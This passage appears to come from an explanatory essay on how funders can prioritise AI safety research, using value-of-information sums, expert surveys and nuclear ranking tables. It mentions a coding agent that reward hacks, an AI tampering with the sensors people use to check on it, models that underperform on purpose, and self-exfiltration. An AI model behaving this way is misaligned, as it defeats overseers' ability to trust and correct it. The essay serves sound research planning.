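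A high importance score can mislead in the same way. Suppose the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, and the safeguard still costs 20. At p = 0.02, the company now expects to lose 200 if it does nothing, so it hires the programmer without waiting for a study. The answer is worth 19.6, and no answer about this mechanism can be worth more than the 20 the safeguard costs. When the possible harm is huge and the protection is cheap, the company should buy the protection. Research is worth a great deal only if the protection is expensive too, for example if it means withdrawing a profitable system.

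The value of an answer also depends on the company's options. In the last row of the table, the answer is worthless because the company's only safeguard is too expensive. If the company could switch the agent off at a cost of 60, the same answer would be worth 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 8. A cheaper safeguard can be worth more than any answer. At p = 0.9, an engineer who cut the safeguard's cost from 150 to 20 would save the company 70. Learning for certain whether the problem was real would then save only 2 more. So engineering is the better use of money for mechanisms that are important and well understood.

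### An answer that would redirect money

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning on a much larger scale in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He listed questions whose answers would change how funders spend money and what work people choose. One of the first was how hard it will be to align AI, meaning to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. If there were good arguments that this will be very hard, Karnofsky thought funders should spend heavily on spreading those arguments and getting AI developers and governments to cooperate. Given good arguments that it won't be, they could help the companies and countries most likely to use powerful AI wisely to get there faster.

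These responses are opposed, so the calculation differs from the one for the coding agent. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard, and suppose that either mistake does harm M. A funder acting on its best guess does M × min(p, 1 − p) of harm on average, and a perfect answer would prevent all of it. The answer is then worth most at p = 0.5, where ignorance is greatest. But the mistakes are probably not equally bad. If speeding up AI when alignment is hard does 100 units of harm, and pushing for caution when it is easy does 20, the answer is worth most at about p = 0.17. Above that, the funder would push for caution even without the answer.

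Karnofsky also asked which experimental results would be most informative about the difficulty. Researchers could run those experiments or, if they aren't possible with today's models, ask forecasters to predict the results. He considered it just as useful to work out how bad a world run by misaligned AI would be as how likely it is. In the formula for the coding agent, these are L and p, and a funder who is wrong about either may choose wrongly.

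It is still unclear how hard alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, reaches the conclusion in its title even though it considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Anyone who thinks the good behaviour of current models settles the question would need to explain why it will last as models become more capable.

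An answer is also more valuable to some people than to others. Karnofsky was thinking of funders who would move their money in response. By this arithmetic, the answer has no value to a company that will release its next model whatever the research finds, although it might have value to a regulator.

### Studies that cost money, take time and can be wrong

Real studies are imperfect, so suppose a study of the coding agent gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not reward hacking is common. Again let L = 100, C = 20 and p = 0.2, and imagine 100 companies that each run such a study. Reward hacking is common at 20 of them, and the study detects it at 16. It also gives a false positive at 16 of the other 80. The 32 companies with a positive result each hire a programmer, which costs 640 in total. The four companies where the study missed the problem lose 400 in total. The average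 cost is therefore 10.4 per company, compared with 20 without the study. This makes the study worth 9.6 per company, or 60% of the value of a perfect one.

The same study is worth nothing at p = 0.02. Of 1,000 companies, it would detect the problem at 16 and raise a false alarm at 196. Only about 8% of the companies with a positive result would have the problem, so their expected loss would be about 8, which is less than the programmer costs, and they would ignore the result. For a positive result to justify hiring the programmer, the study would have to be right more than about 92% of the time. At p = 0.9, it would have to be right about 97% of the time for a negative result to justify not hiring one. A small, rough study is most useful when a decision is already close. When people are confident and a mistake would be expensive, a study is only worth doing if it is very good.

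If the study costs 5, the net gain falls from 9.6 to 4.6. Delay reduces the gain further. Suppose the study takes six months, and the losses and the programmer's wages both build up evenly over a year. The company can use the answer for only the second half of the year, so the gain before costs is 4.8. A study costing 5 then leaves the company worse off by 0.2.

An answer may also stop applying before anyone can use it. Owen Cotton-Barratt called this problem "nearsightedness" in his Future of Life Institute interview. Researchers might spend years making today's kind of neural network transparent, only for the first AI of broadly human ability to have a quite different design. A 50% chance of that would roughly halve the work's expected value, unless some of what they learn still applies. Studies of systems already in use lose less value this way, though we may learn less from them about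 the systems people fear most.

### Dividing a budget

How much a funder should spend on a question depends on how much the next grant would add. The total value of an answer isn't enough to decide this, because the first researcher on a neglected question usually finds out more than the fiftieth.

Suppose each grant halves the chance that a question stays unanswered. The answer to question A is worth 16, so successive grants to A add 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The answer to question B is worth 6, so successive grants to B add 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. A funder with five grants should give each one to the question where it adds the most, which means funding A twice, then B, then A, then B, for a total of 18.5. Giving all five grants to A because it ranks higher would add only 15.5.

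In general, let Vᵢ be the value of answering question i and Pᵢ(eᵢ) the chance of answering it with effort eᵢ. The funder wants to make the sum of Vᵢ × Pᵢ(eᵢ) as large as possible while total effort stays within the budget. If one more month of work would add more to question A than the last month of work is adding to question B, moving that month from B to A raises the total. The funder can keep making such improvements until the next unit of effort is worth the same everywhere:

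Vᵢ × Pᵢ′(eᵢ) = λ for every question that gets effort,

where Pᵢ′ is the extra chance of an answer per extra unit of effort and λ is the common marginal value. A question gets nothing if even its first unit would add less than λ. The ranking of the questions doesn't appear anywhere in this rule, and the top question may deserve no more money if it already has plenty.

The rule assumes that returns diminish from the start. Some research yields almost nothing until a team has the right equipment or has worked together for several years. A funder who judged only the next grant would never begin such research, because the first grant would look like a waste. It makes more sense to compare what a serious attempt would achieve, at its full cost, with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

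Answers may also be worth little on their own. Suppose a safety plan works only if researchers solve both problem A and problem C, and they have a 90% chance of solving A and a 5% chance of solving C. Raising the chance for A to 100% improves the plan's chance by half a percentage point (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). C is a bottleneck in the sense that raising its chance to 15% improves the plan's chance by 9 points, which is 18 times as much.

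*Focus on the Hardest Part First* argues for starting with the hardest part of a project, because time spent on the easier parts is wasted if the hardest part turns out to be impossible. The essay accepts that starting with an easier part can make sense if doing so helps with the hardest part or shows whether it can be solved.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often compare problems by their importance, tractability and *neglectedness* (how little effort a problem already receives). The terms vary; *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, for example, uses "scale" for importance.

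The three can be quantities that multiply properly, unlike grades. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa defines tractability as the fraction of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. If each doubling solves a similar fraction, the gain from one more unit of effort is roughly proportional to

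importance × tractability ÷ current effort.

Dividing by current effort accounts for neglectedness. Suppose solving either of two problems is worth 100 units, and doubling the effort on either solves 10% of it. A sixth researcher joining five on one problem adds about 2.6 units of value, while a fifty-first joining fifty on the other adds about 0.29. A new researcher therefore adds about nine times as much value on the neglected problem.

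Under one pattern of diminishing returns, the rule of equal marginal value implies that the best division of effort gives each problem a share proportional to its importance times its tractability. A problem then counts as neglected if it gets less than this share. A problem that gets little effort because it is unimportant or intractable does not need more.

Kwa argues that tractability varies less than people might think. If doubling the resources spent on a baseline problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same chance. Kwa believes most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, and gives the example of a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by one doubling. The range from 1% to 100% per doubling is the factor of 100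 in his title. If he is right, a funder shouldn't dismiss an important, neglected question too quickly because it looks difficult. But the argument assumes steady returns to each doubling, and it doesn't cover questions that have no answer or that nobody can answer in time.

Importance means nearly the same thing in this framework as in a PIRT, but the framework has no equivalent of state of knowledge. State of knowledge describes how much people know now, while tractability describes how fast more work would add to that. Gaps in knowledge can be easy to fill, as when cask designers needed data that reactor operators already had, or very hard to fill, as with how a model that recognises tests behaves in everyday use. A PIRT that grades knowledge but not tractability would give both cases the same score.

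People may understand little about a question because nobody has worked on it, or because hundreds have tried and failed. A neglected question is an opportunity, but repeated failure suggests that the next researcher will probably fail too, unless they have a new method. A panel should therefore record how much work a question has already had, and separately estimate what another year's work would achieve. Some surveys of AI experts already ask about tractability separately.

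Karnofsky considered the questions on his list highly important and neglected, and estimated that organisations together employed fewer than 20 people to work on such questions full-time. But he called most of them extremely hard to investigate productively, and expected most people who tried to give up early. He suggested that a person first imagine working on a question for a day, then read the background, then try for a day, then for four weeks, and stop as soon as they got nowhere. Each step gives some evidence about tractability before the person commits to the next.

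The three criteria suit problems better than research questions in one respect. When the coding company already plans to hire a programmer, a study is useful only because it might find the mechanism harmless and show that the company doesn't need one. But the criteria would seem to give a study with that finding a score of zero, because it solves no part of the problem.

### Do researchers choose easy questions?

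In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth raises an objection to giving weight to tractability. He compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park. Wentworth believes most AI safety researchers work on easy problems and avoid those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

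His main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two imaginary new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the evidence that people can check is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and his funders continue to support him. People can easily see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to tell whether his work reduces the danger. If many researchers go through the same process, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem was worth solving.

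Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Another imagined researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She wonders how to check on it without reliable sensors, sees no way to start and turns back to an easier version of the problem. She may then decide that this version is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

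Wentworth deliberately doesn't try to prove that most work is misdirected, and refers readers to arguments elsewhere, including Nate Soares's *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge*. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up, and he argues that current research neglects this. Whether Wentworth is right about the whole field depends largely on such arguments. The selection effect is plausible without them, and Wentworth concedes that even with this effect, the easy problems could still be the right ones.

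Later reviewers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about it, and one argued that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation by tractability. The rule of equal marginal value supports this argument when an easy result has value of its own. For example, better detection of reward hacking in a coding agent helps the company that runs it now, even if it does nothing about a future system that could deceive its makers. The argument fails when the easy result matters only as part of a plan whose hard part is nearly hopeless, as with problems A and C above.

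The same reviewer repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, but a few people still do good work. This is a fair answer to the claim that the field is failing, because the average project is weak evidence about the best ones. It doesn't much help a funder, who still has to choose projects and could choose them for the wrong reasons.

Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that people can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the final problem. Basic science often progresses this way. A researcher with an easier problem can also usually discover a mistake by running an experiment, while someone who works for years on abstract theory may not find out that it was irrelevant. Wentworth might reply that following curiosity is too slow if powerful AI arrives soon, so the disagreement is partly about how much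 time is left.

It is also hard to know which problem is the bottleneck, because researchers hold very different views of how AI might go wrong, and each view implies a different one. If five problems each have a 20% chance of being the bottleneck, a researcher who devotes a career to one of them has an 80% chance of having chosen wrongly, whether or not they can solve it. Easier work might help to narrow the list.

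*What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AI companies advance towards more powerful systems while they presented this work as safety, a concern that none of these replies addresses. If that is true of a project, its marginal value may be negative, and it would not be worth funding however tractable it was. A funder should therefore estimate how much a project would speed up AI, which the usual three criteria don't cover, as well as how much it would improve safety.

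Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing one. One reviewer thought he was wrong about the background of the people already entering the field, and Wentworth offers little evidence beyond his own experience that physicists would do better. Funders can address the selection effect more directly by having experts judge how much a successful answer would matter before anyone considers how easy it is to get. They could also pay for good accounts of why an attempt failed. In Wentworth's story, Alice leaves without being rewarded for what she learned, although the next person to try the problem would want to know it.

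Calculation can worsen the bias towards questions that are easier to study. Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress on AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model suited technical projects best because they give clearer feedback than research on strategy or ethics. A funder that ignored whatever the model couldn't measure would favour the easier questions simply because they could be quantified.

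### Spreading effort when the scores are uncertain

A funder's doubt about its scores isn't enough reason on its own to spread its money. Suppose each grant to question A has an expected value of 5 and each grant to question B an expected value of 4, however many grants they have already had. A funder that cares only about the average result should then give everything to A, even if both figures are little better than guesses, because each grant moved to B loses 1 on average.

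The most common reason to spread funding across questions is diminishing returns, since A's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. Another is that early grants reveal which questions are tractable. Suppose a funder has ten grants and two questions, each with a 50% chance of being tractable. Each grant yields 10 if its question is tractable and nothing otherwise. Giving all ten grants to one question yields 50 on average, and so does committing in advance to give five to each.

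Suppose the first grant to a question reveals whether it is tractable. If the funder gives one grant to each question and the other eight to whichever proves tractable, the average rises to 70. Trying one question first, and moving to the other only if the first fails, raises the average to 72.5 because it wastes fewer grants, but it takes longer. If powerful AI may arrive soon, starting both at once is probably worth the slightly lower average.

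Random errors in the scores also affect how effort should be divided. When experts rate a hundred questions, the top question often ranks first partly because its few raters happened to be generous, so its true value is likely to be lower than its score. The top area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, for example, had only three raters. A sensible correction is to move each score towards the average of all the questions, and to move it further if few people rated the question or if they disagreed. This brings the scores closer together, so the best division of the budget is more even.

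This kind of spreading works only if the questions don't all fail for the same reason. A funder might support ten projects on how to read the internal workings of today's language models. If the systems that matter most have a different design, all ten could become irrelevant. Five of those projects combined with work on, say, how developers could agree to slow down would therefore give more protection. It helps to write down the main assumption that each question's value depends on, and to check how much of the budget would be lost if that assumption were false.

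Spreading money across more questions also has a limit, because every project has fixed costs, such as hiring people and building the software for its experiments. A grant that covers only these costs produces no answers. A funder with enough money for three serious attempts should choose three questions and not fund a fourth, even if its score is almost as high.

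## What have AI experts ranked highest, and on what scales?

To divide a budget well, a funder needs estimates of how much each question matters and how far more money would advance it. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts to collect such estimates for technical research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the survey in May 2025. Saeri and colleagues consulted five times as many experts for their 2026 Delphi study but asked about harms rather than research.

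### Fifty-three experts on 105 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues built their list mainly from recent reviews of the field, then revised it with the help of about 15 specialists. It has 105 areas in 20 categories, such as robustness, privacy and hardware security. The list excludes policy and governance, so a funder can't use the results to judge whether a new safety test is a better use of money than work on a treaty.

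The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers it had picked as examples of work in each area. Some categories drew few answers at first, so the last 45 invitations went to experts in those. When the survey closed in March 2025, 53 people, about one in ten of those invited, had rated at least one area. Each expert chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them. They made 546 assessments in total, about ten per expert but only about five per area.

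The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get what they call a promise score, with a maximum of 25. Multiplying treats the ratings as measured quantities, although they only rank levels of agreement.

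They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top eight, the bottom three and two others, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
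| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how AI systems behave together | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of AI systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
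| 44 | Controlling access to a model's weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can generalise better | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | How training methods favour some solutions | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The geometry of the training problem | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as being about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Every area on interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30. They therefore recommend that a funder with less than $10 million and a two-year horizon support tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and ways to measure and monitor groups of AI systems.

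The three lowest-ranked areas are mathematical studies of how neural networks learn. Their raters had chosen that category as one they knew, so the low scores probably don't come from rivals in other fields. But the definitions put such work at a disadvantage, because a theory that takes ten years to produce results should score badly for tractability over two years, however valuable it eventually proves. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this.

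The definition of tractability also explains why access control came 44th. Access control helps prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The experts rated access control as important as tests for deception, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Protecting the supply chain for hardware and software got 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers got 4.00 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years for such security work. A government could reasonably start with these areas and leave the highest-ranked areas to smaller funders.

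Many real grants are much smaller than the $10 million the experts had to imagine. O'Brien and colleagues mention a 2025 call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of less than $2 million each. An area that scores 4.25 for what $10 million would achieve might score much lower for a fifth of that sum, particularly if the work needs expensive computing.

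### How firm is the ranking?

Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all strongly agreed that it mattered. If one had answered "neutral", the area's promise score would have been 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. Six of the top ten areas had only three or four importance ratings.

Even areas with more raters are hard to separate when the experts disagree. Monitoring AI agents came fourth. Building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically came 45th, with the widest disagreement in the survey. Its average importance was 3.92, with a variance of 2.63 among 12 raters, so at least one of them must have given it the lowest score. The two areas' average importance scores differ by 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.5, so a different sample of experts might well have narrowed or even reversed the gap.

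Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do, also divided its raters, as did data centre security. The experts agreed most about finding hidden abilities, which had the smallest variance and the most raters. This makes it a safer choice than the areas that scored higher. Raters also agreed closely on two other high-scoring areas, monitoring AI agents and securing groups of AI systems.

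O'Brien and colleagues describe their top 15 as areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15 averaged less than 4 on tractability. Safety in interactions between AI systems scored 3.86, and understanding how language models reason scored 3.50. Two areas that meet both thresholds ranked 16th and 19th, so a funder applying these thresholds should use the full results.

The 29 areas dropped for having too few ratings include everything in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models. They also include tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research. Too few experts rated these areas to conclude that experts consider them unimportant. The lack of ratings is most likely due to the respondents' backgrounds. Of the 43 experts who described themselves, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science,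 and 7% in public policy or governance.

The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether experts favoured their own research. They asked experts to rate only areas they knew, which made the ratings better informed but meant that different people rated different areas. If testing specialists are more optimistic than security specialists, testing areas will rank higher even if they are no more promising. Rating only familiar areas also weakens the encouraging finding that 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 or more on both scales, because people who rate about ten areas in fields they know will usually find one they believe in.

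The survey also didn't measure how much money each area already receives. O'Brien and colleagues call tests of dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized", but their evidence from the survey is mostly indirect. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. Yet AI companies, government institutes and non-profit groups already run such tests, and Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents. Another grant might still do a lot of good, but an area's promise score doesn't measure the effect of additional funding.

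In written comments, some respondents raised issues that the scores don't capture. One worried that research on predicting new abilities could help developers build more capable models, which might cancel out its benefits for safety. Another comment was that researchers may find the hidden abilities they already suspect but miss those nobody has thought of. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list of 105 areas. The list was already dated by the time the results came out, because of developments such as the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

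### Two hundred and seventy-two experts on 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals and a public form. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

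The study ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts could read the ratings and each other's written reasons. Except for one question about their top concerns, they rated only the risks they knew about, so the number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The levels are scored from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on minor harm, 40 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would therefore give a mean severity of 0.1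 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6.

The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario with no new safeguards and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario with practical, cost-effective ones. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the second scenario short, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

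| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe in five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave dangerous capabilities a mean severity score only 0.05 higher than that of false information, yet thought them 1.7 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The mean obscures this difference because it counts every step between levels as one point. On the financial scale, the step from negligible to minor takes losses from under $10,000 to up to $1 million, while the step from severe to catastrophic takes them from at most $10 billion to at least $100 billion.

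A reader who cares mainly about catastrophes should therefore sort by probability, which changes the list. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's at roughly 17%. This risk isn't in the top five for severity, but it would rank above false information on probability. The exact order is still uncertain because the intervals overlap a lot. The intervals also measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so even narrow ones could miss the truth if all the experts made the same mistake.

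Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for the two leading risks fell to 12%, both for weapons and cyberattacks and for dangerous capabilities, and the estimate for conflicting goals fell to 9%. Environmental harm was also at 12%, but it had the fewest raters. Inequality and unemployment was at 11%, as was concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%.

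Combining these figures as if the risks were independent would be a mistake. With 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask about this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

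Every expert saw the whole list for a separate question about top concerns, and the resulting order was different. Relying too much on AI systems ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked well-publicised risks outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

### What the rounds did to disagreement

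Repeated rounds are meant to remove disagreement caused by misread definitions or overlooked arguments, and to expose any that remains. The study's main results include no figure for how far opinions moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from them how well this worked. In later rounds, the questionnaire already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but may have encouraged experts to leave them unchanged.

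At the end, most experts expected harm around the "substantial" level, but they still differed sharply over the probability of a catastrophe. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. Existing computer crime provides at least some evidence for estimates about cyberattacks.

The experts disagreed widely in their comments on conflicting goals. One expected that by 2030 the best models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would allow long and sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Another doubted that any current AI system was advanced enough to form its own goals. An average of their probabilities would describe neither view and would hide the question that divides them, which might be a better research topic than the risk as a whole.

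Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The experts agreed far more at the extremes of the scale. They reached the study's threshold for consensus in 81% of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

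The researchers distinguish disagreement about who is exposed to a risk from disagreement about who ought to be responsible for it. Exposure is largely a factual matter that better evidence could settle. Views on responsibility depend largely on values, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplied the computers, so funding more data collection would probably not resolve that disagreement.

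### Trying to turn the risks into research questions

One can try to use both surveys to convert the ranking of risks into a ranking of research. The table below pairs each of the five most severe risks with the closest research areas on O'Brien and colleagues' list. The pairing is a rough judgement based on the areas' names and descriptions.

| Risk | Closest research areas | Promise |
|---|---|---|
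| Dangerous capabilities | Tests for deception and scheming; finding hidden abilities | 20.19; 18.59 |
| Competition between developers or states | None | – |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests for help with weapons; tests of hacking ability | 20.22; 19.13 |
| Concentration of power | Methods for reducing concentration of power in AI | Too few ratings |
| False information | None named for it | – |

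The conversion works fairly well for two of the five risks. Competition can't be converted because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave concentration of power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, but O'Brien and colleagues' list has only one area on it, which too few experts rated. Someone who read only the survey of research might therefore miss this risk.

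Even where the risks and research areas overlap, they don't correspond one to one. With better tests of hacking ability, a developer would know how dangerous a model is, but somebody would still have to withhold the model or add safeguards. Controlling access to weights, like anomaly detection, is relevant to many risks, because a thief could use a stolen model for almost anything on the list.

The risks are also much broader than research questions. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker who misuses a commercial chatbot, and research that helps with one may not help with the other. Saeri and colleagues say that dividing the risks more finely would have made a three-round study too much work for the experts, who already had to judge many combinations of risks, people and industries.

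Lack of transparency, the difficulty of explaining why an AI system made a decision, is one of some entries on the list of risks that are gaps in knowledge or otherwise not harms in themselves. It could make many of the other risks worse. When experts rate its severity alongside fraud and pollution, their score combines the damage they think it does by itself with its contribution to the other risks. A funder would learn more from asking which decisions people can't explain, and what they would do differently if they could.

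Saeri and colleagues say they didn't ask experts which safeguards would work or how tractable each risk is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that summarises the study, nevertheless groups several of the experts' comments as views on "tractability". In one, an expert describes concentration of power as "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This is a reason to expect technical fixes to fail, but a single comment can't tell us how experts as a group would rate tractability. Saeri and colleagues add that if a risk is catastrophic and nobody can reduce it with the available tools, the right response may be to restrict the use of AI, pause its development or help society adapt. A high place in a ranking of research doesn't imply any of these responses.

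### Lists that come from discussion

Many of the field's best-known lists don't include expert votes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of the several good overviews of technical safety research, including the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, ranks research directions. The Singapore document groups research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. This grouping shows a newcomer what the field covers, but it is little help in choosing between two proposals because both will usually fit somewhere on the list.

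Discussion has an advantage over a questionnaire because participants can write down why something is a problem. The comments on child safety in the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, for example, amount to a judgement about the state of knowledge, though without a score. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, an area held back mainly by slow adoption might simply have received a middling score for tractability.

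A 2026 Oxford review of open problems in managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems also sorts the problems by why they are open. This is close to what a funder needs to know, because such sorting can separate gaps in knowledge from failures to act.

In an older example of scoring by authors, a 2022 table rated AI safety problems for importance, tractability and neglectedness. O'Brien and colleagues left out neglectedness three years later. Scores from a few authors reflect only those people's views and don't show how much other experts would disagree. The table is four years old, which is a long time in this field, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

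### The missing score

Neither of the two large surveys scored state of knowledge, and a low tractability score does not necessarily mean that little is known. Access control scored low on tractability because the engineering is expensive, and mathematical theory probably scored low for other reasons.

Disagreement among experts is also a poor measure of how little is known. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, experts agreed most closely on finding hidden abilities, which includes detecting models that underperform on purpose. They agreed that this work is important and that money would help, but they may well have agreed because they all know how little anyone can say about models' hidden abilities. People can also know the facts of a case equally well and still disagree about who should be responsible.

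A survey could easily ask how much is known about each item, but the items would have to change. An expert can say how well anyone can predict when a model will underperform on purpose. It is much less clear what it would mean to know the effect of "evaluation methodology and metrics", one of the areas in the 2025 survey, because that is an activity, not a mechanism. The nuclear panel on spent fuel could score knowledge partly because every item on its list might change a measurable outcome.

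The table below compares these exercises, with Uuk and colleagues' survey of policy measures and the panel on spent fuel included for contrast.

| Exercise | Who judged | What they judged | Scales | State of knowledge scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 experts | 105 research areas | Importance and tractability, 1 to 5 | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, three rounds | 24 risks | Probability of five levels of harm; vulnerability and responsibility, 1 to 5 | No |
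| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts | 27 policy measures | Agreement that a measure would work; technical feasibility | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Contributors, by discussion | Research topics | None | In words only, for some topics |
| Oxford review, 2026 | Its authors | Open problems in risk management | Sorted by why each problem is open | Indirectly, through the reason |
| Table of problems, 2022 | Its authors | AI safety problems | Importance, neglectedness and tractability | No |
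| Nuclear panel on spent fuel | About ten experts per session | 32 physical phenomena | Importance: high, medium or low | Yes: known, partially known or unknown |

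## How reliable are expert scores, and can calculation replace them?

All of these exercises depend on expert judgement, and a panel can score every question and still be wrong. Organisers can prevent some errors by running the panel carefully. They can also test experts on questions with known answers, or calculate importance from a model instead of asking experts to rate it. Testing and calculation both work much better for reactors than for AI.

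### Who is on the panel, and what they think the question is

Different panels can produce different tables for the same accident. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2006) compares three tables for a large break in the cooling system of similar reactors. One came from the NRC's early work on best-estimate simulation, and the others from the reactor companies AREVA and Westinghouse. All three included the flow of water out of the break and the emergency water that bypasses the core. Only AREVA listed the effect of the spacers that hold the fuel rods apart, and only Westinghouse listed the density of the fuel after a rod bursts. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the companies counted starting conditions, such as the pressure in the emergency water tanks, and the NRC mostly didn't.

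Gol-Mohamad and his colleagues consider this a serious problem. They propose that every panel start from a shared catalogue, which they expected to make panels more consistent, though they didn't test this. A catalogue also can't help with anything its compilers missed.

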